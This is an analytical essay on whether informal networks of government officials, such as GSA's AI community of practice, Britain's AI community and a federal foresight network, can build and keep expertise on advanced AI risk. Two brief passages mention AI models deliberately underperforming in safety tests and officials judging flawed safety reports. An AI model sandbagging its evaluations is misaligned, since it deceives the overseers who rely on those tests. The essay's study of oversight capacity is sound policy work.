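The General Services Administration (GSA) launched its AI community of practice in 2019 with the federal chief information officer, Suzette Kent. Babitch, who led the community, announced in *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice* that Kent and the head of GSA's technology service would be its executive sponsors. The community aimed to speed up the "thoughtful adoption" of AI across government, and its kickoff event covered chatbots, the use of AI in making grants, and a way to decide which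 problems suit AI. Federal employees joined by signing up to a mailing list.

So the community had senior sponsors from its first day, but GSA kept describing it as a grassroots group. GSA's *Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice (AI CoP) Annual Report* for fiscal 2023 says in a single sentence that it is a "grassroots platform" and that it was established under the AI in Government Act of 2020. Congress passed that act about a year after the community launched, so the act cannot explain why the community exists.

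The community's legal basis has since changed. GSA's *About the community* lists its authorities as the AI Training Act of 2022, two memoranda from the White House budget office and two of President Trump's executive orders. The Training Act requires the budget office to train federal buyers and programme managers in AI, including its risks, such as discrimination and threats to privacy. The Act doesn't require GSA to run a community, but it gives GSA a good reason to keep one. The community is now somewhere between sponsored and chartered, with a steering committee of officials from seven agencies that meets at least monthly.

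### Attendance and competence

The community grew from 1,219 members at the start of fiscal 2023 to 2,895 at the end, with members from 90 federal and local agencies. It held 27 government-wide events that year. The largest was a series of six sessions by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI in September 2023, where 4,842 federal employees attended at least one session. By early 2025 the community had over 12,000 members, according to GSA's *Community of Practice*, although it held only 13 events in fiscal 2024.

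It is unclear what membership means. At least 1,947 of the people who went to a Stanford session were not members at the end of that month, since there were more attendees than members. Of the year's 1,676 new members, 1,035 joined in September, when the sessions took place. Many of them presumably signed up for a course. If they did nothing afterwards, they are on a mailing list and have taken some training, but do not belong to a community in Wenger's sense.

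GSA reported that 83 percent of attendees at the Stanford sessions were satisfied and that 69 percent came to at least two. Total attendance was 13,598, so the average person went to 2.8 of the six sessions. The most popular session was on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. These are good numbers for voluntary training, and they suggest demand among officials, which supports the premise that some will learn unprompted.

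Someone can enjoy several lectures on foundation models and still be unable to judge whether a developer's safety test was any good. GSA did not publish results from any test of what attendees knew before or after the lectures. Its table of outcomes for the year listed "Increased AI literacy and awareness" next to the growth in membership. A large lecture series can raise awareness, but growth in membership is not evidence of literacy.

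The community's mission is to promote the adoption of AI, which would not lead GSA to measure expertise in advanced AI risk. The community's events mostly show agencies what other agencies have built. Officials who learn this way may become better at using AI, but that is a different skill from judging its dangers.

### The responsible-AI group

The best evidence that members learned about risk comes from a much smaller group. In 2023 the community had three working groups, on responsible AI, natural language processing and computer vision. Officials from the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs led the one on responsible AI. The groups met regularly to compare tools and methods, and that year they published an AI governance toolkit and a set of "data model cards". The cards appear to be an adaptation of the model card, a short standard document that describes what a model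 is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails.

This looks more like a community of practice than anything else in the annual report does. People from different agencies met repeatedly, worked on a shared problem and produced tools that others could use. Writing a model card template also teaches a relevant skill, because the writers have to decide what a reader needs to know about a model and what its makers might leave out. Maria Patterson, a fellow at the Department of Labor, credited the community's diversity of thought with shaping her responsible-AI work. A single testimonial on GSA's own website is weak evidence, but it does concern her work rather than whether she enjoyed a talk.

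"Responsible AI" in government usually means preventing harm from an agency's own systems, such as an algorithm that wrongly denies someone a benefit. An official who has learned to ask for evidence about such systems is better prepared to judge a claim about AI and biological weapons, but would still need to know how developers test for dangerous abilities and why those tests can fail.

GSA's later list of the community's topics does not include responsible AI. It has working groups on running the community, such as event planning and outreach, and "practice areas" on generative AI, reinforcement learning, AI security, natural language processing and computer vision. Responsible AI would now most likely come up in the security group, though AI security often means protecting an agency's systems from attackers. Members may also have moved the responsible-AI discussions into other groups.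 GSA describes the practice areas as community-driven, so members interested in advanced AI risk could perhaps start their own.

### A new name from the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), agencies must make the change in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gives the new term the same meaning that US law already gives "artificial intelligence", and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

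By 4 November GSA had renamed its group the SI Community of Practice. Its stated mission is now the "responsible, trustworthy, and effective adoption of SI technologies". The budget office's memoranda on the same page still have "AI" in their titles.

The renaming matters little to members who want to learn about procurement, but it is more awkward for those who want to discuss advanced AI risk, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A session on the risks of super intelligence could now be about losing control of such a system or about a chatbot giving the wrong office hours, so officials will have to specify which they mean.

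The name change also shows how much control a host has. The group adopted its new name within five weeks of a presidential order, and its members had no more say than those of any other federal programme. A truly grassroots group might have argued about the name or ignored it.

### The British community and a small fellowship

The British government launched a similar community in December 2023. The team that had written the government's guidance on generative AI set it up so that departments could discuss their projects with one another, according to *Celebrating one year of the artificial intelligence community* (2025) by the Central Digital and Data Office, which was responsible for the government's digital policy. A year after the launch, the community had over 1,200 members from more than 100 public bodies, including many from the National Health Service.

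Members need no technical knowledge. They get a monthly online talk, a newsletter and an online group, and the organisers held their first in-person event in November 2024. The official page, *Artificial Intelligence community* (2024), lists AI ethics and security among the talk topics, so members probably hear something about risk. But the organisers' survey asked members who they were and where they worked. In early 2025 the organisers were also setting up a board for senior staff to coordinate the adoption of AI.

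A council lawyer and a hospital software engineer may both enjoy such talks, but they are unlikely to develop a shared practice by listening. They are much like the butchers' apprentices, who were near the work but could not watch anyone do it.

Imperial College London's 2025 AI policy fellowship was closer to an apprenticeship. Over nine months, 20 senior civil servants met in person four times, and each worked on a project with an Imperial academic as mentor. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes projects on AI's effect on the civil service workforce, the use of language models to summarise evidence, and Britain's computing capacity. One project, on making AI explain its decisions in safety-critical settings, was closely related to the question of how an official can judge a system.

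The fellowship was also about using AI well, but its session on evaluation would be useful to the organisers of all these programmes. Government evaluators advised the fellows to record a baseline before introducing an AI tool, since otherwise nobody can tell what it changed, and to use random assignment where feasible. They also warned that people are bad at estimating how much time a tool has saved them, so a survey should ask how long a task took last week. By these standards, satisfaction scores and membership totals are very weak evidence of whether a community works.

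### Officials who study advanced AI risk

No country seems to have a publicly documented standing community of officials devoted to advanced AI risk. The closest example is a training course that Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at Britain's AI Security Institute, developed with a colleague there. It has reached over 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The course aimed to teach them the basics of what frontier AI can do, and Wallich says demand was high.

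This is encouraging evidence that officials want to learn, and the teachers came from an organisation that tests unreleased models. But the institute has a mandate, so the course does not show what officials can do without one. It also doesn't show whether the 400 stayed in touch. Wallich, one of the course's two creators, has since left government for the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that works on AI safety.

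Formal bodies have worked directly on AI risks. In November 2024 the US testing centre announced a task force with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments to test AI models for dangers to national security. Its members were representatives chosen to carry out a task, which makes it a team rather than a community of practice in Wenger-Trayner's sense. Officials outside it, such as someone at the Treasury who worries about AI and bank fraud, could not join just to learn.

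| Programme | People | What they do | What organisers have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI community | Over 12,000 | Mailing list, meetings, online training, topic groups | Membership, attendance, satisfaction |
| British AI community | Over 1,200 | Monthly talks, newsletter, online group | Membership, members' jobs and locations |
| Imperial fellowship | 20 | Nine months of sessions and a mentored project | Projects |
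| AI Security Institute training | Over 400 | Course on frontier AI | Number trained |

The lack of public evidence is weak evidence that no such community exists. A group that discusses confidential test results, or that never asked permission, would have good reason not to advertise. Some officials who worry about AI surely meet, in a chat group or over lunch. But an informal group hidden from outsiders cannot show them that its members have learned to judge a risk.

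### A test of learning

A survey that asks officials what is missing from a developer's safety report would show what they know, but not whether a community taught them. To find that out, the community's organisers could test members on a mix of sound and flawed reports. Each member could read a two-page summary concluding that a new model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus. The conclusion would be reasonable in some versions, while others would contain a deliberate flaw, such as the developer having tested an earlier version of the model or stopped asking after the model's first refusal.

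The sound versions are necessary because a course on AI risk might just make people more suspicious. Suppose that before joining, members object to 30 percent of the flawed summaries and 20 percent of the sound ones. A year later, they object to 60 percent of the flawed ones but also 50 percent of the sound ones. The gap is still 10 points, so they are no better at telling the two apart. If they still objected to only 20 percent of the sound ones, the gap would have grown to 40 points, and they would be better at telling them apart.

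A study of what members learn would need a comparison group, because people who join an AI community are keener than their colleagues and would probably have read more about AI anyway. If a course has more applicants than places, the organisers could choose by lottery and test all the applicants at the end. Suppose each person reads one flawed summary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share who spot the flaw, at the 5 percent significance level, the organisers would need about 90 people in each group. The American and British communities could both easily recruit that many, but a fellowship of 20 could not.

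A further comparison would help to show whether members learn from one another. Half of them could discuss the summary with others before answering, while the other half worked alone. If the discussion groups did no better, the members would have little to teach one another and the government might as well pay for lectures. Organisers could also check whether members who had joined two years earlier did better than recent joiners, as Lave and Wenger's account of newcomers would predict. However, the less interested members would have dropped out by then, which could also explain the difference.

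The test can only include flaws that someone already knows about, and some problems, such as a model deliberately underperforming, may not be visible in a written summary. The organisers would have to write new summaries every year as testing methods changed. They would also need someone to write the answers, and the people best qualified to do so work for AI companies, a few universities and nonprofits, and the AI security institutes.

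### Who teaches the officials

Communities of officials already rely on outsiders for much of their teaching. Stanford designed the American community's largest training series, and a Stanford researcher sat on its steering committee that year. The British community has had speakers from universities, the Alan Turing Institute and leading technology companies. Regular contact with outside experts is one of Probst and Borzillo's conditions for success, and novices who teach only each other may become more confident without learning much.

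Companies have also had a more direct role in the American community. In 2023 the community ran two "Applied AI Challenges", in which vendors competed to show their products to agencies. The healthcare challenge drew 53 submissions and the one on large language models drew 88. Of the 236 people who attended the language model event, 168 were from government. GSA described the purpose as sharing information from industry to help agencies adopt AI. Officials could learn a lot at such an event about what AI can do, but probably much less about how it fails, because vendors had only ten minutes to impress potential customers.

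Relying on companies to teach officials would be a bigger problem when the subject is advanced AI risk. Developers know their models best, so officials who refused to learn from them would miss a lot. But developers also write the safety reports that officials need to be able to criticise. A company might teach its own testing method accurately and in detail, but never mention that a rival uses a stricter one. Officials who had learned only from that company would probably judge its reports by its own standards.

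Universities are more independent, although many take money from AI companies, and academics usually cannot examine unreleased models. AI safety nonprofits have people who understand the tests, but they tend to attract staff who are already worried. A government testing institute best combines access and independence, but it has few people to spare. Wallich points out that slow security clearance can also stop outside experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

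Every available teacher has a drawback, so a community should avoid relying on just one. It could invite a developer to present the safety case for a model that is already public, then invite a critic who has tested the same model, and let members question both. Officials rarely get to see specialists cross-examine each other about AI. The communities in both governments already meet monthly, so they could try this without a new budget.

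## How long networks without a mandate last

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that a group of officials will outlast its founders and a change of political leadership. Testing this requires deciding what counts as survival. The group's name can stay on a web page that nobody updates, and its members can keep helping one another for years after the last meeting. An activity such as a monthly call can continue with entirely different people. The group's function, meaning whatever the government could do because the group existed, can pass to another office or be lost even while the calls continue.

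A network can keep its name and meetings after it has lost its expertise. For example, eight officials might start a monthly call to critique developers' safety reports. Six years later, thirty people might join the same call to watch a vendor demonstrate a new assistant, with nobody on it able to spot a flawed safety test. A network can also continue without its name, as the American AI community did when it kept meeting after a presidential order took its name away.

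The premise needs the function to survive. Outsiders mostly see membership counts and meeting notices, which are evidence about the name and the activity.

### The Federal Foresight Community of Interest

Strategic foresight means planning for several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Like AI risk, it deals with things that have not happened, and few American agencies are required to do it. The best account of how agencies do it without being required to is *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* (2019), by Greenblott, O'Farrell and colleagues at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They interviewed people in 19 federal agencies and two outside experts, and published summaries in a supplement, *Foresight in the Federal Government*.

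According to the summaries, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs noticed in 2011 that the department was planning only a year or two ahead, and wanted it to plan 10 to 20 years out. Staff searched for other agencies doing the same and found a few groups with little contact between them. The State Department had already led a cross-agency exercise in 2005, Project Horizon, which used scenarios set 20 years in the future, but whatever contacts it created had apparently faded within a few years.

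James-Christian Blockwood, then at Veterans Affairs, organised the Federal Foresight Community of Interest in 2013, according to AAI Foresight's *Sharing Foresight Knowledge and Experience*. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government, described the network as "organic, informal" in *The Long Road to Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* (2016). Nobody had ordered other agencies to join. But the secretary of Blockwood's department had asked for the work, so the network had some indirect help from the top.

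By January 2016 the community had about 150 participants from about 30 agencies and met quarterly, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *What Is Strategic Foresight?* (2016). AAI Foresight says more than 50 agencies, perhaps because it counted every agency that had ever sent someone. The members were drafting a charter but planned to stay informal for the time being. In July 2016 the Bureau of Prisons hosted the community's joint meeting with an international network, and close to 100 people registered.

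Blockwood had moved to the Government Accountability Office by then, and others were running the community. An undated article in Homeland Security Today names two co-chairs, from the Coast Guard and Veterans Affairs. The community was still meeting in spring 2019, when it celebrated its fifth year and its volunteer organisers announced a website (Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five*). So the network had outlasted its founder's move to another agency and the change from President Obama to President Trump, as the premise requires.

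The community's effect is harder to judge. Greenblott and colleagues called it "a significant factor in the growth of foresight in the Federal government", but they were members and had no comparison with a government that lacked such a network. The Academy attributed progress inside agencies largely to leaders who valued foresight. Agencies could also borrow from each other without the community's help. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began foresight work in 2010, it adapted five scenarios that the Coast Guard had already written. The community more plausibly helped the EPA, whose foresight pilot invited speakers from other agencies to explain their methods.

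The study also found that foresight was "not fully institutionalized". According to the summary in First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020), most agencies had between half a post and two posts for it, and many interviewees wanted a central hub, possibly in the White House budget office. An interviewee from the IBM Center for The Business of Government thought the community was good for sharing information but poor for starting projects. Six years of meetings had spread a method but had not given most agencies the posts or the duty to use it.

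### Whether it still meets

It is unclear whether the community still meets in 2026. Accounts of its meetings become sparse after 2019, and there seem to be no public reports of one in 2025 or 2026. The Partnership for Public Service's *A Case for Foresight*, apparently from 2024, mentions the community as the route to a formal government-wide capability but describes no meeting. The 2025 cuts could easily have ended it, though nobody seems to have documented that. But a group that runs on an email list can go on for years without anyone writing about it.

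Some of the work to promote foresight has moved outside government. In 2024 three people from a consultancy, a research corporation and a network of democracy funders launched the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance, with Blockwood on its advisory board. In Compass' *A Bold Call for the Creation of a U.S. Office*, the founders say that past efforts did not embed foresight at the highest levels of government. They want a permanent Office of Strategic Foresight. An executive order could create one, but they think that to last it would need legislation and a director who is not a political appointee and whose term does not follow the electoral cycle.

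The plain-language volunteers also concluded, after about a decade, that they needed a law. The foresight campaigners still do not have the law they want. Robin Champ, a founder of the alliance and former Secret Service strategist, wrote in Homeland Security Today's *2026 Homeland Security Threat Forecast* (2026) that agencies had still not consistently built foresight into planning, budgeting and policy. The EPA's researchers had found something similar seven years earlier.

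### How groups end

The interview summaries are unusually useful because some interviewees described groups that had ended. Most of these groups worked inside one agency, so they are only partly comparable to a cross-agency network.

The FBI's Futures Working Group went dormant after it lost its managers' support. It started in 1998 at the training academy in Quantico with a core of nine people, and grew to about 60 participants from the FBI, state police, universities and companies. It never had a full-time post or a budget above $100,000 a year. Middle managers supported it at first, but they rotated quickly, and their successors had no incentive to maintain something with no short-term benefit. When Greenblott's team spoke to the group, apparently around 2017, it had been dormant for two years. It had just moved to the FBI's Training Division, where people were friendlier to it, so it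 may have revived. Nobody had ever tried to connect its work to the bureau's planning, which left it independent but also meant that nobody in charge depended on it.

The EPA's foresight work has ended twice and resumed each time, after gaps of several years. In the early 1990s the agency set up a formal futures unit in its policy office, but a reorganisation abolished the whole office. Later in the decade staff in the finance office organised a Futures Network, and the research office scanned for emerging issues for a time in the mid-2000s. This work declined because of retirements "and other factors". A third effort, the pilot, recruited a 19-member panel who could each spend up to a tenth of their time on it.

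The Office of Personnel Management's foresight team shrank from four people to one and was inactive for about a year. FEMA once had a community of practice of 1,100 people, mostly state and local officials. It became inactive, for reasons not given in the interview summary, while FEMA's own foresight staff continued working.

Groups can also end because they succeed. The Year 2000 committee was informal for only about a year before the chief information officers' council absorbed it, and the need for it ended on a known date. Absorption would probably be good for a network on AI risk, because members would get a charter and someone who had to listen to them, but the network would no longer be surviving without a mandate. Success is unlikely to remove the need for such a network, since developers keep releasing new models.

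### The arithmetic of departures

Suppose each organiser of a network has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year, nobody replaces those who go, and each departure is independent of the others. One person is still there after five years with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, and has therefore gone with probability 67 percent. For *n* organisers, the chance that all of them have gone is

(1 − 0.8⁵)ⁿ,

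which is 30 percent for three organisers and 4 percent for eight.

The 20 percent figure is invented but plausible for an unpaid role, because a promotion or a busy new boss can end someone's involvement just as a resignation can. It is too low for military officers, who usually change posts every two or three years. For that reason, the Marine Corps and the National Guard deliberately mix uniformed and civilian staff in their foresight groups.

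Although there is only a 4 percent chance that all eight organisers leave within five years, there is a 20 percent chance that at most one remains. A lone organiser has a 20 percent chance of leaving in the following year. If lone organisers who leave find a successor half the time, the chance of the role falling vacant drops to 10 percent a year, or 41 percent over five years. That is slightly lower than the 45 percent chance that two organisers who never recruit anyone both leave in that time.

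A network on AI risk would probably also lose its experts faster than its other members, because AI companies want to hire them. Suppose that three of the eight organisers can judge a safety report, and that each of these three has a 40 percent chance of leaving each year, compared with 20 percent for each of the others. After five years, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one organiser remains, but a 78 percent chance that all three experts have gone. The most likely outcome is that the network still meets but has no organisers who can judge a safety report.

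### Departures that happen together

The calculation assumes that people leave independently of one another. A reorganisation breaks that assumption because it removes several colleagues on the same day.

Suppose all the organisers work in one office, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that a reorganisation abolishes it. Each person's total chance of leaving is still 20 percent a year, including the risk of reorganisation. The office has a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of surviving five years. If it does, there is still a 58 percent chance that any given organiser has left for other reasons.

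| Organisers | All gone after five years, independent departures | All gone after five years, with a possible reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 67% |
| Three | 30% | 37% |
| Eight | 4% | 24% |

The reorganisation does not change a lone organiser's chance of leaving, but it makes the group of eight about six times as likely to lose everyone. Recruiting more organisers barely helps after that, since even a hundred in the same office would all leave together 23 percent of the time. The EPA's futures unit had this weakness, and more enthusiasm inside the unit would not have saved it.

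A network with organisers in eight different agencies would be much safer, because it would lose only one person if one agency reorganised. Cross-agency networks have this advantage over specialist units, and it may partly explain how the foresight community got through its early years. But it protects the network only if agencies make their decisions separately.

### The cuts of 2025

In 2025 one set of decisions reached almost every agency, and the federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent, according to Baehler, a public administration scholar at American University. The losses did not fall at random. In February agencies dismissed large numbers of probationary employees, who are usually recent hires and easier to remove. Later in the year the cuts closed whole offices, including some at NASA and the EPA. If the losses had been random, a group of eight would have had a one in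 a hundred million chance of losing everyone.

A judge ordered the government to make clear that it had not fired the probationary staff for cause, and agencies offered some people their jobs back. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* reports that not everyone accepted, and that agencies later laid off some of those who did. Eos belongs to the American Geophysical Union, which was a party to the lawsuit. Reinstated officials who expect to be dismissed again are unlikely to volunteer to organise anything.

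Recently hired AI specialists were especially exposed to the dismissals. The Biden administration began a drive to hire them in late 2023 and reported more than 200 hires by July 2024. Federal probation lasts one year, or two in some kinds of appointment, so many of them were probably still on probation when the dismissals began. There seems to be no public count of how many the government lost. President Trump had also frozen hiring on his first day in office, so a network in 2025 had little chance of replacing members who left, and the dismissals fell first on the newcomers who might have taken over.

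### Whether a mandate would have helped

Turning a network into a formal office does not guarantee that it will last. The political scientist David Lewis found that roughly 60 percent of the agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. He also found that agencies with more protection from presidential control, such as fixed terms for their leaders, tend to last longer. An office's legal basis matters too, because Congress would normally have to pass a law to abolish an agency it created by law, whereas a president or department head can close an office created by order.

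Two offices that many people in government technology admired had only the weaker kind of protection. The White House set up the US Digital Service in 2014, after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, and GSA started its digital team, 18F, the same year. Vinton, Overmann and Barofsky (2026), in *Introducing Digital Service Retros*, date the end of both to 20 January 2025. That day, President Trump signed an order renaming the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and making it the home of his cost-cutting programme. GSA closed 18F on 1 March. PLAIN's unpaid network, which is almost two decades older, outlasted 18F.

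The Digital Service is a good test of the four senses of survival. The office kept its initials, its place in the president's executive office and some of its staff, but its main purpose changed from building better public services to cutting costs. On an organisation chart, it would appear to have continued. Vinton and colleagues point to large investments in digital teams by state and local governments, so some of the function has grown elsewhere, but those teams cannot fix a federal website.

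The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the most prominent foresight office in the government, had more standing than either. It dated from 1973, reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, and had a budget of $15 million to $20 million a year to study how future wars might go. It had just over a dozen members, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. On 13 March 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo "disestablishing" it, reassigning its staff and cancelling its contracts (Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025)).

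The *Office of Net Assessment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites an October 2025 Washington Post headline reporting that Hegseth had restored the office and downgraded it. A memo can bring back a formal office because its posts, budget line and files exist officially, but it can't restore a network whose members have scattered. A memo can't abolish a network either, because there are no posts to cut. A hostile administration has to discourage the members one at a time or dismiss them for other reasons.

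A statute makes an office harder to close, but political leaders can still move its work elsewhere. Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, and in November 2025 the administration announced that it would move much of the department's work to other agencies without a new law.

### Groups with a permanent host

Some informal groups survived 2025. The Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum, which calls itself an informal group, has a large email list and is sponsored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's page *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum Meeting* listed a quarterly meeting for 15 April 2026. NIST has a legal duty to write security standards for federal agencies, so it would want to hear from the forum's members under any president.

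The Federal Forecasters Consortium, which brings together officials who forecast such things as employment and energy demand, held its 26th conference on 9 October 2025, during a government shutdown. George Washington University hosted it, and the sponsors included the Federal Reserve Board, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Veterans Affairs (GW Center for Economic Research's *FFC/2025*). The theme was the risks and opportunities of AI in forecasting. A university can host a conference when federal buildings are closed, and with so many sponsoring agencies the consortium does not depend on any one of them.

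The Coast Guard's foresight programme, Evergreen, combines volunteers with a permanent host. Two full-time staff manage it, and another 20 to 25 people from different offices help when needed, partly because taking part is prestigious. The programme was 23 years old when Scoblic studied it in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* to learn how such programmes take root and survive. Evergreen runs in four-year cycles that end shortly before a new commandant takes office, so the incoming leader gets a report when writing a strategy. Most candidates for commandant have already taken part in Evergreen, so it depends less than other groups do on winning over a new leader.

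A network on AI risk could copy parts of this without a mandate, by timing its best work for the weeks when new appointees arrive and inviting officials who are likely to be promoted, but it could not have the two full-time staff.

### Groups that leave no record

All of these cases are flawed as evidence because they include only groups that somebody wrote about. A group that met three times and then folded is unlikely to appear in a study. If 100 informal groups had started in 2013 and each had a 30 percent chance of folding in any year, about 17 would be left after five years. A researcher who interviewed those 17 would meet committed organisers who had kept going through difficult times, and might easily conclude that such groups tend to last.

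Passionate volunteers may help a foresight network last, but nobody can say how much without knowing how many such groups failed. The IBM Center's interviewee told the EPA team that foresight work had lasted longer in agencies where participation was voluntary and the people involved were passionate about it. The FBI's group also had passionate volunteers, who kept it going for well over a decade on almost no money, but it went dormant when the managers changed.

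The known endings are probably gentler than the typical one, because networks that failed completely, with nobody to revive the work or remember it, are the most likely to be missing from the record. The EPA's Futures Network appears in the study because the agency later took up foresight again and the people doing it knew the history. The FBI group had somebody left to interview. Groups that still meet out of sight are missing too, which biases the record the other way, though probably by less.

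A better estimate would need a list that recorded groups as they started. GSA could easily produce one, since it hosts communities for federal employees and knows when each began. It could take every community that started in a given year, check five years later which were still meeting, and ask a few members of each what they could do that they could not do before. Their answers would show which groups had lasted and which had only kept their mailing lists.

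## When unmandated expertise changes decisions

The last premise of the optimistic argument is that a group of officials changes at least some government decisions through its expertise. A group can have expertise, contacts in every agency and twenty years of meetings without changing any. In 2008 a few American officials began talking after work because they wanted agencies to manage risk better, and eight years later the White House budget office made their method compulsory. In January 2020 a group of doctors and officials began warning one another by email about a new coronavirus. They judged the danger well, but the federal government did not begin to do what they wanted until the middle of March.

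### What counts as influence

The mildest influence is making leaders aware of an issue. A minister may ask a better question because officials kept mentioning that a model can deliberately underperform in a test. A group can also persuade agencies to share a standard, such as a checklist for reading developers' safety reports. A binding rule goes further because it also covers agencies that did not support the idea. In a crisis, a group may influence a single decision, such as whether to ask a cloud company to shut down machines immediately.

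A group can have one kind of influence without the others. For example, the Year 2000 committee wrote standards that agencies used, but the pressure to repair systems on time came mostly from above.

In each case the test is what would have happened without the group. Suppose a rule had a 40 percent chance of passing within ten years anyway, and a group's work raised that to 60 percent. If the rule passes, there is only a one in three chance that the group made the difference, even though its members will feel that they did, because the rule would have passed without them in 40 of every 60 such cases. This estimate is a little generous, since it assumes that the group never turned anyone against the rule.

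Nobody can observe the 40 percent, and the available evidence tends to overstate the group's influence. Most of what we know about the early meetings comes from people who were there. Officials also form groups around ideas that are already becoming popular elsewhere, so that popularity may explain both the group and the rule. A decision maker who hears the same advice from five people may not remember who said it first.

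### Enterprise risk management

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means weighing all of an organisation's risks together. A student loan agency might have separate teams for fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Each team can rank its own risks, but nobody compares the worst fraud with the worst computer failure when money is short. Under ERM, the agency puts all its risks on one list, and its leaders decide which to spend money on reducing and which to accept.

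Companies adopted enterprise risk management before governments did. The first federal body to use it across the whole organization was probably the Office of Federal Student Aid, which hired a chief risk officer in 2004, according to FCW's *What exactly is enterprise risk management?*, an article adapted from a report that Doug Webster co-wrote.

In 2008, Webster, then the Labor Department's chief financial officer, looked for other federal executives interested in ERM. Hardy (2020), a member of the group, recalls that they talked outside working hours and planned their first conference entirely by phone. They first met in person at the event, which drew 50 people. Webster also introduced ERM to the budget office that year, according to a biography published by AGA, an accountants' association.

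The budget office did nothing visible about it for about five years. In a 2010 survey of federal finance executives, only five reported a formal risk process with a chief risk officer. A year later, half the respondents thought their organisation's enterprise risk management (ERM) was adequate, but only 29 percent had an office responsible for risk. One respondent described their ERM as a set of committees that covered each part of the balance sheet, which is just financial risk management. The enthusiasts incorporated their group in 2011 as the Association for Federal Enterprise Risk Management (AFERM), with Webster as its first president.

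Karen Hardy had meanwhile struggled to set up a risk programme at the National Institutes of Health, because she could not find a blueprint for a federal agency. She wrote one, and the IBM Center for The Business of Government published it in 2010. By 2014 she was the deputy chief risk officer of the Commerce Department. When she gave her name on a conference call between agencies that year, Mike Wetklow, a budget office official, interrupted to ask whether she had written the report. He had found it very useful for explaining ERM to his colleagues. The next day he emailed to ask if she would help write the government's policy.

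Hardy had also started a monthly call at Commerce and invited about five agency leaders. After a few months she asked them whether to include someone from the budget office, and they agreed. The call grew into an informal ERM Council, which she chaired for most of five years. ERM was already part of her job, and her department's chief financial officer strongly supported the call, so the council had a sponsor from the start.

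In July 2016 the budget office rewrote Circular A-123, its instructions to agencies on internal control, the checks that keep an agency's money and operations in order. OMB's *Management's Responsibility for Enterprise Risk Management and Internal Control* (2016) required every executive agency to develop an enterprise risk management (ERM) capability and to draw up an annual risk profile listing its main risks, what it is doing about each, and how much risk remains after that. The budget office defined "must" as a requirement to follow in all cases. The first profiles were due by 2 June 2017, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016).

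### What the ERM group can take credit for

The budget office might well have adopted ERM without Webster or Hardy. Canada and Britain already used it in government, and accounting firms were promoting it. In 2013, Congress's audit office, GAO, was revising its internal control standards, which gave the budget office a reason to reopen the circular. The budget office also asked the agencies' chief financial officers that year what they should work on together, and ERM was their first choice.

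That choice might be the group's doing, since Webster had been a chief financial officer and had spent five years talking to people like them. It might also have come from the officers' own experience. FCW reports that they felt in control of financial risks but were struggling with the other kinds.

Hardy claims that her council showed the budget office that agencies were interested, and so "influenced and supported" the decision to revise the circular. FCW's article names a different working group, which the budget office set up under the chief financial officers, and does not mention Hardy's call. Both accounts come from participants, and both may be right. There is better evidence for the influence of Hardy's report than for that of her council, because a budget office official said they had used the report and then recruited her. One person can write a report alone, so if the report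 mattered most, the case supports individual expertise more than networks.

The network probably made the rule come sooner and made it easier for agencies to follow. Stanton, a former president of AFERM, argues in *Increasing Adoption of Enterprise Risk Management in the U.S. Federal Government* that a network suited the United States because its government is less centralised than those of Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2016 many agencies had people who knew how to draw up a risk profile, and two weeks after the circular the government had a manual, the *Playbook* (2016) from the Chief Financial Officers Council and Performance Improvement Council.

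The rule was also firmer than its drafters had predicted. In early 2015, Wetklow said the new version would be "less of a mandate" and would not cost agencies much, according to Federal News Network's *OMB's A-123 rewrite to flip risk management on its head* (2015).

### Better decisions or more paperwork

Agencies did what the circular required, but it is much less certain that they made better decisions as a result. Four years later, the Partnership for Public Service and Deloitte's *Mastering Risk* (2020) found that many agencies had procedures, committees and risk profiles. But programmes that worked in isolation often had no part in leaders' critical decisions, and some specialists feared that ERM would become a "check-the-box" exercise.

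Guidehouse's *Government Enterprise Risk Management 2024 Survey Results* (2024) looks more encouraging at first. Among responding officials, 85 percent worked in an organisation with a formal ERM programme, and 66 percent said ERM information had improved management's decisions. About a quarter said it had prevented a significant negative event.

There are reasons to discount these figures. Guidehouse, a consultancy that advises agencies on risk, sent the survey to AFERM's mailing list, and 65 percent of the respondents worked in risk management, so they were mostly rating their own work. A year earlier, only 32 percent had reported better decisions. Decision-making does not improve that fast, so the change probably reflects who replied.

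A question about committees is more informative, because respondents report what a body does instead of rating how good it is. The share who said their organisation had a senior risk council that considered risk together with strategy and performance fell from 51 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024. The share whose council looked only at risk rose from 25 to 35 percent. ERM was supposed to replace councils that discuss risk separately from everything else. The same doubts about the sample apply here, but risk staff have little reason to exaggerate this failing.

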